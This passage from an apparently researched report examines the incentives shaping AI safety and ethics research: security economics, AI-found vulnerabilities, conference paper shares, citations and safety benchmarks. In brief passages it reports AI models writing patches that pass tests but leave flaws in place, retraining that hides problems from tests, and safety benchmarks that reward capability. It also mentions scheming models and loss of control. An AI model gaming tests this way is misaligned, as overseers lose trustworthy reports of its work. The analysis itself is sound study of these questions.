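The result may not carry over to firms. The students had no formal security training and worked for marks, on games that held little sensitive data and were never released to the public. In the password experiments, freelancers behaved much like students, which suggests that students are not unusually careless. But employees also answer to managers, work to deadlines and maintain older code. Some companies link pay to security, as Microsoft does for its senior executives, but no comparable controlled experiment has tested such a scheme.

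### Security and dissent at work

A serious failure often changes less inside an organisation than one might expect. In *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2025) surveyed 863 developers, recruited largely through online communities. In almost half of the cases of a breach, code security did not improve afterwards or improved only briefly. The developers were generally interested in secure coding, and their attitudes were weakly related to how seriously their employer took it. Ryan and colleagues point out that a company can release successful software without security but not without its main features. They also cite earlier research on developers who were inclined to leave certain flaws in place because this saved them support calls.

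A developer who objects may face retaliation. TechRadar's *Retaliation, gagging, flawed oversight* reported that 53% of British software engineers had suspected wrongdoing at work and that 75% had faced a backlash the last time they reported it. The figures come from a 2023 press release, *75 of software engineers faced retaliation last time they report wrongdoing*, by Engprax, which sells software audits and investigations and so benefits from worry about badly run software. The polling firm Survation questioned 280 engineers on one day in October 2023. TechRadar mentioned neither the sample size nor what Engprax sells.

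The 75% figure applies only to the 116 respondents who had reported something, as Computer Weekly's *Software engineers worry about speaking out* made clear. That is about 87 people, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points even if the sample was representative. Engprax nevertheless extrapolated to 145,000 engineers across the country. The survey also used broad definitions, with wrongdoing including negligence, bribery and environmental damage, and retaliation ranging from dismissal to "being treated differently". It is reasonable evidence that British engineers who complain often suffer for it, but it doesn't show how often they suffer for raising security problems or slowing a release.

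Academic research suggests the same but doesn't provide a better rate. In 2023, Widder, Zhen and colleagues described the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees, and found that insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives limited what these people could do about their concerns. Hunt and Ferrario (2022) reviewed the literature on whistleblowing in software engineering and found little on whether whistleblowing works. Most of that literature treated speaking up as a matter of individual conscience, so it offers little guidance on what an employer could change.

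### Finding flaws and fixing them in 2026

AI has recently made security flaws much easier to find. Language models can search code at a scale no human team can match, and the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities has grown accordingly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 entries published in 2026 by 9 November. That was nearly twice the 2025 total of about 48,000.

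Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, and tracks these reports in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an article in Infosecurity Magazine, summarises VulnCheck's analysis of that ledger. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, VulnCheck counted 5,276 flaws. Maintainers had fixed 217 of them. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's total findings grew by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

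The real gap is probably smaller. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares Anthropic's own dashboard with an analysis by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. On the dashboard, maintainers had released repairs for 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix privately in their own products. Well over half of the ledger's entries had appeared since early September, so some maintainers may have had little time to respond.

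Differences in reward explain part of what remains. Someone who finds a flaw gets public credit and sometimes a bounty. A maintainer has to check the report and write a fix that breaks nothing else, usually for little recognition and no extra money. False reports add to the work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, published 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had nine left to assess. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many were arriving.

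Anthropic faces the same bottleneck. By October it had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Fixing flaws is also harder than finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six complicated, serious flaws. The models rarely produced a complete repair. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Better pay for maintainers would help, but it would not make fixing flaws as easy as finding them. Some delays may also do little damage. Of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers were known to have used two.

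Anderson had anticipated the flood of reports. He imagined a program with a million flaws, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find one. A defender with ten million hours will find about 10,000, which leaves a 1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. (Anderson gave 100,000 and 10%, but those figures would require ten times as many hours.) The software company receives so many reports that it stops reading them. Improving the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, might remove a whole class of flaws at once. Whoever did this could do more for security than thousands of bug reports, but would earn little under any scheme that paid by the report.

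### How far the comparison with AI goes

The economics of software security apply best to AI harms that fall on people other than the customer. When an employer buys a hiring model, an applicant it unfairly rejects bears the loss and usually can't prove the mistake. That applicant is in nearly the same position as the British bank customer. Someone choosing between two chatbots also knows little about how either would behave in rare and dangerous situations, and the developer may not know much more.

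Measurement is harder in AI safety. Security specialists share a catalogue of flaws and can usually agree on whether a given flaw exists, yet they still dispute how many Glasswing has fixed. Safety researchers have no equivalent count for a model's tendency to deceive or to resist control. If warnings per line of code can rank the less secure app as safer, a single AI safety benchmark could be an even worse basis for bonuses, especially if developers can train a model to pass it.

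AI models and ordinary software differ even more in how they can be repaired. A programmer can usually correct a security flaw by changing particular lines of code. Unwanted behaviour in an AI model can seldom be traced to one place, and retraining the model to remove it can alter other behaviour or merely hide the problem from the test. "Get it right by version 3" also works only if people can recover from the failures of versions 1 and 2. They could with an office program, and perhaps they can with a chatbot that gives bad travel advice, but a company cannot issue a patch after permanently losing control of a model.

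The security experiments also provide little evidence about careers. They show how programmers handle an assigned job, not whether security specialists earn less or wait longer for promotion. The freelancers' decisions to accept or decline the job are the closest to a career choice, because doubling the fee doubled the share willing to take the secure version. But researchers choosing a field consider more than pay, and in universities much depends on whether their papers get accepted and cited.

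## How often safety and ethics papers are accepted and cited

Several groups have counted the safety papers that conferences accept, but nobody appears to have published an acceptance rate for safety or ethics papers. One of these groups has also compared the citations of safety papers with those of other AI papers.

### Safety's growing share of conference papers

A tracker released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety (work on misalignment and the dangers of highly capable models), ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. Safety made up 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019 (0.3%), 370 of 8,905 in 2024 (4.2%) and 999 of 11,979 in 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year, but this probably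 matters little because the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers. Only about 16% of the 2026 safety papers had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the field's institutions.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied a similar method to 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Seven are mainstream conferences on machine learning or language processing, and three (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) specialise in ethics and society. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), with the biggest jump between 2023 and 2024, when their share went from 1.5% to 4.0%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so the ethics share stayed between about 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025.

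The two counts agree closely where they overlap, at 6.1% and 6.4% for 2025, but they are not independent. Both used DeepSeek language models and nearly the same four classes, and the tracker's three conferences supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers. If the shared definition is too broad, both counts will be too high.

Silva and Oduro checked their classifier against a model from another company. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics papers, but agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of the papers they kept. One of the two researchers then judged the 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original classifier on 73% of them. In the first round of sorting, every mistake this researcher found was a paper wrongly kept. Nobody checked papers on which both models agreed, so shared errors would have gone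 unnoticed. Still, such errors seem unlikely to have produced a thirteenfold rise in five years.

Safety research has grown unevenly. About 72% of the safety papers concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to follow human wishes. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, concern keeping control of untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Students who choose safety because they worry about catastrophe would therefore have few conference papers on those subjects to build on.

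### Where ethics papers appear

In 2025, ethics made up 4.2% of papers at the seven mainstream conferences, and safety made up 6.4%. The ethics share had fallen from the years just before, but it was still somewhat larger than in 2020, when it was an estimated 3%. Safety grew far faster over the same period. The 2020 estimate starts from the 318 ethics papers accepted that year by all ten conferences together. The two ethics conferences held that year accepted 138 papers of every kind, so even if nearly all of those were about ethics, roughly 200 ethics papers must have appeared at mainstream conferences.

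Research on race has remained more concentrated at the specialist conferences. Silva and Oduro identified 254 papers that focus on race. The three ethics conferences published 139 of them, despite publishing only 2.5% of all the papers, while the four machine-learning conferences published 30. No safety paper's abstract mentioned Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro take this as evidence that the prevailing idea of safety leaves out harms that Black people already suffer.

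Part of that result follows from the definitions, because the classifier labeled most work on social bias as ethics. The figures on where race-focused papers appear do not have this problem, but they count only accepted papers, so they do not show whether mainstream reviewers reject such papers or researchers prefer an audience that knows the subject.

### Why other counts look different

Other counts show a much flatter trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used keywords to find "responsible AI" papers, a category that combines safety and security with fairness, privacy and transparency. These made up about 8% of papers at each of four general AI conferences in 2025, and the report describes the share as flat since 2019. Safety and security was the largest part of the category and grew by 23% between 2024 and 2025, compared with 13% for fairness.

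The total may have stayed flat because work on aligning language models grew rapidly while older work on robustness and explanation declined. The keyword lists probably also miss papers. Silva and Oduro's safety and ethics classes together account for 10.6% of mainstream papers in 2025, compared with Stanford HAI's 8%, even though Stanford HAI includes more subjects. Some of that difference may come from the language-processing conferences, which only Silva and Oduro covered.

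The paper counts depend more on how safety is defined than on how ethics is defined. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of the two, with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers with their own and agreed with 81% of the ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. They had classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller count robustness, measures of uncertainty and formal verification as safety. Safety has only recently caught up with ethics under Silva and Oduro's definition, but the two have long been about the same size under Roytburg and Miller's.

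ETO, the Georgetown research tracker, uses the broadest definition of safety but still gets the lowest share. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of AI research. The share is low because ETO divides by every AI article in English that it could find. Roughly a tenth of these apply AI to medicine, for example, and many would never be submitted to NeurIPS.

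ETO has since moved the period to 2019–2024, as *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains. According to ETO's new country tables, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the world total, and to 261,681 AI articles, or 14% of the world total. These figures imply about 56,000 safety articles among 1.87 million AI articles worldwide, a share of about 3%.

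The increase from 2% to 3% is not a reliable measure of growth, because ETO also changed the underlying data. In the earlier edition, American authors contributed to 30% of safety articles, or about 13,500. The newer edition counts fewer articles by American authors, even though it shows American safety output rising by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Growth rates within the newer edition are more reliable. Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries that are in the top ten for both.

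| Source | Papers counted | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 tracker | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Misalignment and dangers of highly capable models | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Much the same | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Also robustness, uncertainty and verification | About 6% for safety and ethics together |
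| Stanford HAI | Four general conferences, 2019–2025 | Safety, security, fairness, privacy and transparency together | About 8% throughout |
| ETO | All AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | Very broad, including undesired bias | About 2% |

### What shares cannot say about acceptance

All these figures describe accepted papers. To learn whether reviewers treat safety papers differently, we would also need to know how many safety papers they rejected. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the conference's main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions across all topics, or 24.5%.

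Suppose 317 of the accepted papers, or 6%, were about safety. That share would be the same whether authors had submitted 1,000 safety papers or 1,600, but the acceptance rate for safety papers would differ. With 1,000 submissions, reviewers would have accepted 32%, well above the overall rate. With 1,600, they would have accepted 20%, and safety researchers would have had reason to complain.

Safety's share of papers rose about thirteenfold from 2020 to 2025 in Silva and Oduro's data. If reviewers accepted about a quarter of safety papers in 2020, as they did of papers in general, then accepting every one in 2025 would by itself have raised that share only about fourfold. Most of the increase must therefore have come from researchers submitting more safety papers. Researchers would probably not have moved into the subject in such numbers if reviewers routinely turned its papers down. But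 they may have come for other reasons, such as jobs or concern about the technology, and put up with a lower acceptance rate.

Researchers could settle the matter for at least one conference. ICLR publishes rejected submissions along with their reviews, so the classifiers that sorted the accepted papers could sort the rejected ones too. Researchers could also use the reviewers' scores to compare papers just above and just below the acceptance threshold.

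Evidence on awards is equally thin. ICLR (2025) gave one of its Outstanding Paper awards to a paper on safety alignment, so safety work can win the highest recognition at a leading conference. But one award is not enough to estimate how likely safety papers are to win, and there seems to be no published tally of awards by topic, for safety or for ethics.

### Citations per article

Safety articles are cited more than the complaint that AI under-rewards safety would suggest. ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. Safety made up about 2% of the articles but received about 3.5% of the citations.

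That ratio differs between editions. In the previous one, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the averages were 33 and 16, a ratio of just over 2. There are also several reasons to doubt that a typical safety researcher has a 75% advantage.

A handful of famous articles can raise an average while most articles attract little notice. ETO's newer data can be used to check this because they separate out the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, as ETO's *Documentation* explains. American safety articles averaged 48.1 citations, compared with 33.9 for American AI articles. Citations to the American safety articles were very concentrated, with the 14% that ranked in the top tenth worldwide collecting 68% of them.

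Safety articles are still cited more on average than AI articles as a whole when the most highly cited articles are excluded. The remaining American safety articles averaged about 18 citations, compared with 10.5 for the remaining American AI articles. This exaggerates the difference a little, because the exclusion removes a slightly larger share of the AI articles. For Chinese articles, where it removes about 13% of both groups, the averages are 14 for safety and 8.5 for AI.

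Differences between countries explain some of the citation gap. American articles tend to be cited often, and Americans write a larger share of safety articles than of AI articles generally. Comparing articles from the same country removes this effect. Safety articles still get more citations than AI articles generally in all nine countries with figures for both, but the lead ranges from 11% in Britain to 94% in Japan, with a median of 33% in Canada. These percentages come from the newer edition, so they aren't exactly comparable with the earlier 75%. An article with authors in two countries also counts fully for both.

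Famous companies do not seem to explain the higher average for safety. Without the six largest American corporate publishers, the national averages are roughly 41 for safety and 29 for AI, almost the same ratio as before. These figures are approximate because some articles have authors from two of the companies or from their foreign offices.

The picture changes inside the companies. Nine appear in ETO's tables for both safety and AI. Safety articles averaged more citations than the company's AI articles in general at four of them, including Amazon and Alibaba, and fewer at the other five. Some of the gaps are large:

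| Company | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 77.9 | 62.3 |
| Amazon | 59.0 | 44.7 |
| Microsoft | 99.7 | 104.7 |
| Meta | 70.5 | 112.2 |
| Nvidia | 61.2 | 102.7 |

The samples are small, with 124 safety articles at Meta and 83 at Nvidia, so one or two popular papers could change the order. But the comparison may be closer to the choice a skilled researcher faces. Someone who could publish on safety at Meta could probably also publish on a new model there, and that paper might be cited far more. ETO's worldwide average doesn't measure what such a person gives up, because it includes much routine applied work in minor journals.

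The evidence from universities is more favourable to safety. At Tsinghua University, safety articles averaged 56.5 citations, compared with 52.4 for AI articles. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the averages were 50.9 and 35.1. For Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), only articles in the top tenth can be compared, and among these safety leads by 12% at Stanford and 45% at MIT.

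Articles gather citations over time, and safety articles are younger on average because the subject has grown faster, so comparing articles of the same age would tend to widen safety's lead. But fast growth also means that many new papers share a small number of earlier papers to cite. An early safety paper may have done well partly because it had few competitors, and a student entering the subject in 2026 has many more.

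The broad definition remains the hardest problem. The average of 28 citations is for a category that includes robustness and undesired bias, and a paper on loss of control might be cited far more or far less. Sorting errors matter less, because random ones would make safety's citation advantage look smaller than it is. ETO trained its classifier with labels from a set of rules, and says each rule had to be right at least 74% of the time. If a quarter of the supposed safety articles were really ordinary AI articles with 16 citations each, the true safety articles would average 32 citations.

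Together, the tests support a smaller citation advantage than the figures of 28 and 16 suggest, perhaps around a third for broadly defined safety research. By the parity standard, this is evidence against the claim that safety is under-rewarded in citations, but not proof, because nobody has compared safety papers with capabilities papers of similar quality from similar teams.

### Who collects the citations

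A researcher's employer seems to matter more than the choice between safety and other topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. Strauss and colleagues divided each paper's credit among its authors, so a company with two of four authors received half a paper and half the citations.

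On this measure, the companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Google DeepMind alone had 69,453 citations, more than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities. Even after allowing for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

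Companies may attract more citations because they have more computing power, better-known products or stronger researchers, and the study cannot separate these causes. Even so, the citation gap between employers is more than three to one, far larger than the gap of perhaps a third between safety and AI in general. This gives doctoral students who want their safety research to be noticed a strong reason to leave the university for a company.

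A single paper can substantially change a company's average citation count. The dataset recorded no citations for OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000. Including them would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to about 480. Because the paper's method serves both safety and usefulness, counting it as safety or capabilities research could also noticeably change the citation record of either category.

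Safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities', under a broad definition that includes testing and reliability. The companies' safety work concentrated on testing models and aligning them before release. Ethics and bias research came overwhelmingly from the universities.

Companies and universities both wrote little about what happens once people use the systems. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and other high-risk areas, and found such terms in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Only about six company papers dealt with behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and no papers from either group covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

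These percentages depend on a short list of search terms. The medical search used "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients or diagnosis. It would also include papers that only describe using AI in a hospital, and only about a quarter of the medical papers it found were about safety.

Low citations do not seem to be keeping companies away from these areas. Company papers in these areas average about 75 citations and university papers 23, almost exactly their averages for all generative AI. Strauss and colleagues instead blame commercial incentives. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may lose customers or have the evidence used against it in lawsuits. University researchers have a motive to investigate but lack the records of how people use the product, which only the company has. This explanation fits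 the multitask and externality arguments, but a count of papers cannot confirm it because it leaves out research that companies chose not to publish.

There appears to be no published figure for citations per ethics paper to compare with ETO's averages of 28 and 16. ETO's safety category includes some ethics research, so its average doesn't describe either subject alone. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead because they considered citations a noisy signal. Strauss and colleagues give total citations for ethics and bias, but these totals depend heavily on how many papers each institution wrote. A useful comparison would also have to cover law and social science journals, where some ethics researchers publish and where a good paper may be cited at a very different rate from one at NeurIPS.

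## Which kinds of safety and ethics research advance an academic career

Citation averages count every paper equally, but some papers take months and others take years. Suppose a researcher can write three papers a year by testing models automatically, or one every two years by studying how people use them. Each of the slower papers would then need six times as much recognition to help the researcher's career equally. Researchers would still drift towards the quicker kind even if reviewers treated both fairly. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, but that figure doesn't show why, and automated tests may simply suit many of the questions.

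### Research that involves people

Some harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, are hard to detect without studying the people who suffer them. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers about what keeps them from doing such studies, and interviewed 17. One interviewee lost the grant for a planned neuroscience study of people working with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. These are two people's estimates for very different projects, and the lower one presumably leaves out salaries, since a few months of a student's pay would exceed it. The real gap is probably far smaller than 300 to 1, but still large enough to influence what a student with no grant can attempt.

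The survey gives less support to the idea that this work hurts careers. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3 as barriers to research with people. They rated the effect on their careers at 0.9 and the effect on publication at 1.0. The time rating may partly reflect career pressure, because spending a year on one study is a bigger disadvantage when rivals publish every few months. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work brings a good result.

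Some junior researchers faced direct pressure. Several interviewees had advisers or institutions that opposed research with people or saw no value in it. One doctoral student planned to make their thesis look like ordinary AI research while fitting in the topics they cared about. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research.

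Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so their interviewees were probably more interested than most in research with people. The low career ratings may understate the problem, because the sample leaves out anyone who gave up on the field. Making studies with people compulsory could encourage the "human-washing" that Bo and colleagues warn of, in which researchers add a few participants to make a weak study look well founded.

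Fieldwork takes longer still. Between March and August 2025, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers who build AI systems with charities, hospitals and public agencies for communities with few resources (*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, 2026). This work requires long partnerships with the people affected, as ethics fieldwork does, though it is not ethics research in the strict sense. One interviewee pointed out that other doctoral students can publish three papers a year, while a student on such a project may spend months on engineering "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper".

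The pressure also changed what the papers contained, in ways a publication count would not show. Early in their career, one interviewee had nowhere to publish fieldwork, so they used to "smuggle" it into papers about new methods and spent much of their effort on technical improvements that were not very useful. One of the paper's authors had added trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers.

Academic rewards are only one reason such projects fail. A team proposing AI for wildlife conservation won over a senior official, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns. Other projects failed because the partner had never collected the necessary data, or because nobody could pay for maintenance. The interviewees saw some improvement, as several leading conferences now have special tracks for social-impact work. All of them had published, so the study misses researchers who could not.

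### Attacks and defences

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards research on attacking AI models more than research on protecting them. Zhang classified the works cited in 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, which are reviews that organise the research on a subject. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang also examined 21 other surveys and calculated a ratio for 15 of them, which averaged 2.15 to 1.

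Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. A review with five attacks per defence and another with five defences per attack would have an average ratio of 2.6, although together they balance. The median of Zhang's 15 ratios is 1.8. The main count also depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review of attacks that need no access to a model's internals cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, while a review of mathematically guaranteed defences cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. With duplicates included, the overall ratio of attacks to defences is 1.4. It falls to 1.1 without the first review and rises to 1.9 without the second.

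The imbalance between attack and defence papers varies by research community. Among the cited papers, those from security venues included 189 on attacks and 90 on defences. The ratio of attacks to defences was even higher at computer vision conferences, but NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defences. On these numbers, a researcher whose career depends on those three conferences has little reason to avoid defence.

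Zhang attributes this to the different standards of proof that the two kinds of paper face. An attack paper has to show one way a model fails. A defence has to work on many models, against attackers who know about it and adapt, without making the model much less useful, and a later attack can still discredit it. A similar difference makes software flaws easier to find than to fix. Part of the difference between attack and defence papers would remain even if reviewers had no preference for attacks.

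The imbalance also has innocent explanations. Researchers have to discover how systems fail before they can protect them, and companies often keep their defences secret. Zhang accepts both points but replies that the gap widened as the field grew, when one might expect defences to catch up. The study does not report acceptance rates or citations for attack and defence papers, so it cannot distinguish reviewer bias from the possibility that attack papers are quicker to write. Either would give researchers who need publications before a contract ends much the same incentive to work on attacks.

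### Safety scores that measure capability

A benchmark, a fixed set of tests with a score, is one of the easiest ways to show progress on safety. But a safety benchmark may reward something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models could get better safety scores simply by being more capable.

They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary ability tests into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale along which the models differ most. That scale accounted for 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. In the table, 1 means an identical order and −1 means the exact reverse. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

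| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
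| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely tied to capability as a typical ability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. A laboratory can improve its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety.

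Their analysis of calibration shows how this happens. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The second is a × (1 − a), where a is the accuracy at that level of confidence. Suppose one model always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always gives 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each, but the first model scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The more accurate model gets the better score, even though the measure is meant to test honesty about uncertainty. A measure that uses only the first part had a correlation of just 0.20 with accuracy.

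One defence of the correlated benchmarks is that researchers can compare a model with itself, before and after applying a safety method. Ren and colleagues reply that such conventions rarely last once a benchmark becomes popular. They attribute safetywashing not only to the pursuit of money and goodwill but also to how people tend to assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is safety research.

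A high correlation suggests that a property, even if it is valuable, will probably improve anyway as models do, so dedicated research adds less. A strongly negative correlation also needs careful interpretation, because a weak model does well on the biosecurity test just by knowing little. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about GPT-5, which might seem less safe than the much older GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help design weapons. Comparing models of similar capability avoids both mistakes.

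Newer tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, seem less closely tied to capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and misalignment scores in its first 21 models, but only −0.16 after expanding to 40. The uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could still be −0.44. Within individual organisations, the correlations averaged close to zero, and models with similar capability differed in safety. This is encouraging for anyone building a career on such tests, although a test that measured only noise would also show no correlation with capability.

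### Judging research without a score

Committees could rely less on scores by reading the research and judging its quality, but this is hard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, each with a label for the one an experienced researcher preferred. Other experts would match these labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best AI model matched them 60% of the time.

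The 77% applies only to the clearest cases. Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rate 135 proposals written by an AI model. When the researchers worked alone, their preferences matched those of other raters 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Agreement rose to 68% when the rater had discussed the proposals with a colleague and felt strongly confident. The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

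Some of the disagreement came from haste. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the text. More reading time would help with those, but it would help less with the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems will behave, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Real grant panels may find it easier to agree, because human applicants' proposals probably vary more in quality than those written by a single AI model.

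Even so, unreliable judgement makes a slow project risky. A researcher who writes six small papers can get a few unlucky verdicts without much harm, but one who spends the same time on a single ambitious study depends on one verdict. A committee that doubts its own judgement also has a reason to count papers instead of judging their quality.

### Credit across two communities

How reviewers judge a paper may also depend on whether they belong to the safety or the ethics community. The two groups are far apart in the co-authorship network that Roytburg and Miller built. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

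They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and concluded that contact depends on a few brokers. But the figure was 53% when authors were labeled at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors. The communities also overlap more than the low rate of joint work suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

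The divide between safety and ethics research could affect academic credit in two ways. First, a paper that combines a fairness audit with a robustness test needs reviewers who value both, and each community may see half of it as irrelevant. Second, researchers with contacts in both communities can find such reviewers and collaborators more easily, which would favour people who are already well known. Roytburg and Miller describe a "high social and professional cost" to crossing the divide, but they did not measure acceptance, citations or jobs. The survey by Bo and colleagues adds a little support. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least, and they preferred studies with people over automated methods by a smaller margin than sociotechnical researchers did. If their reviews reflect the same preferences, ethics researchers who rely on interviews will do worst where technical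 reviewers are most common.

### Whether other research has the same problem

One reply is that every science favours work that is quick and easy to measure. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation applies to any field that counts publications, and the biologists who rushed their protein structures were not working on AI. Majumdar and colleagues cite older research on computing for poor countries that found the same conflict between fieldwork and academic rewards. They think AI's frequent conferences make it worse. But capabilities researchers publish at the same conferences, so the pace cannot explain why safety or ethics would suffer more than other AI topics. A researcher who spent three years watching how nurses use a diagnostic model would have the same trouble whether the aim was to make the model safer or more accurate.

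A better argument is that safety and ethics are harder to measure than capabilities, so a preference for easily measured work hurts them more. No simple test shows whether a defence will survive an attack nobody has invented yet, or whether years of advice from a chatbot will weaken people's judgement. If careers depend on scores, capabilities researchers will neglect some good questions, but safety and ethics researchers may neglect many of their most important ones. This could explain why papers on scheming and on controlling untrustworthy models are scarce, but so could a shortage of people with the right skills. Testing the argument would require comparing how long safety, ethics and capabilities papers take to produce and how much each helps its authors' careers, and nobody seems to have done this.

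## Who funds safety and ethics research, and how much

Specialised safety organisations outside the AI companies depend mainly on philanthropy, and most of that money comes from one funder. The totals have grown very fast since 2024, but they are easy to misread because funders report money at different stages. A pledge is a promise, a commitment is an approved grant, and spending is money the recipient has received.

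### Philanthropic grants for safety

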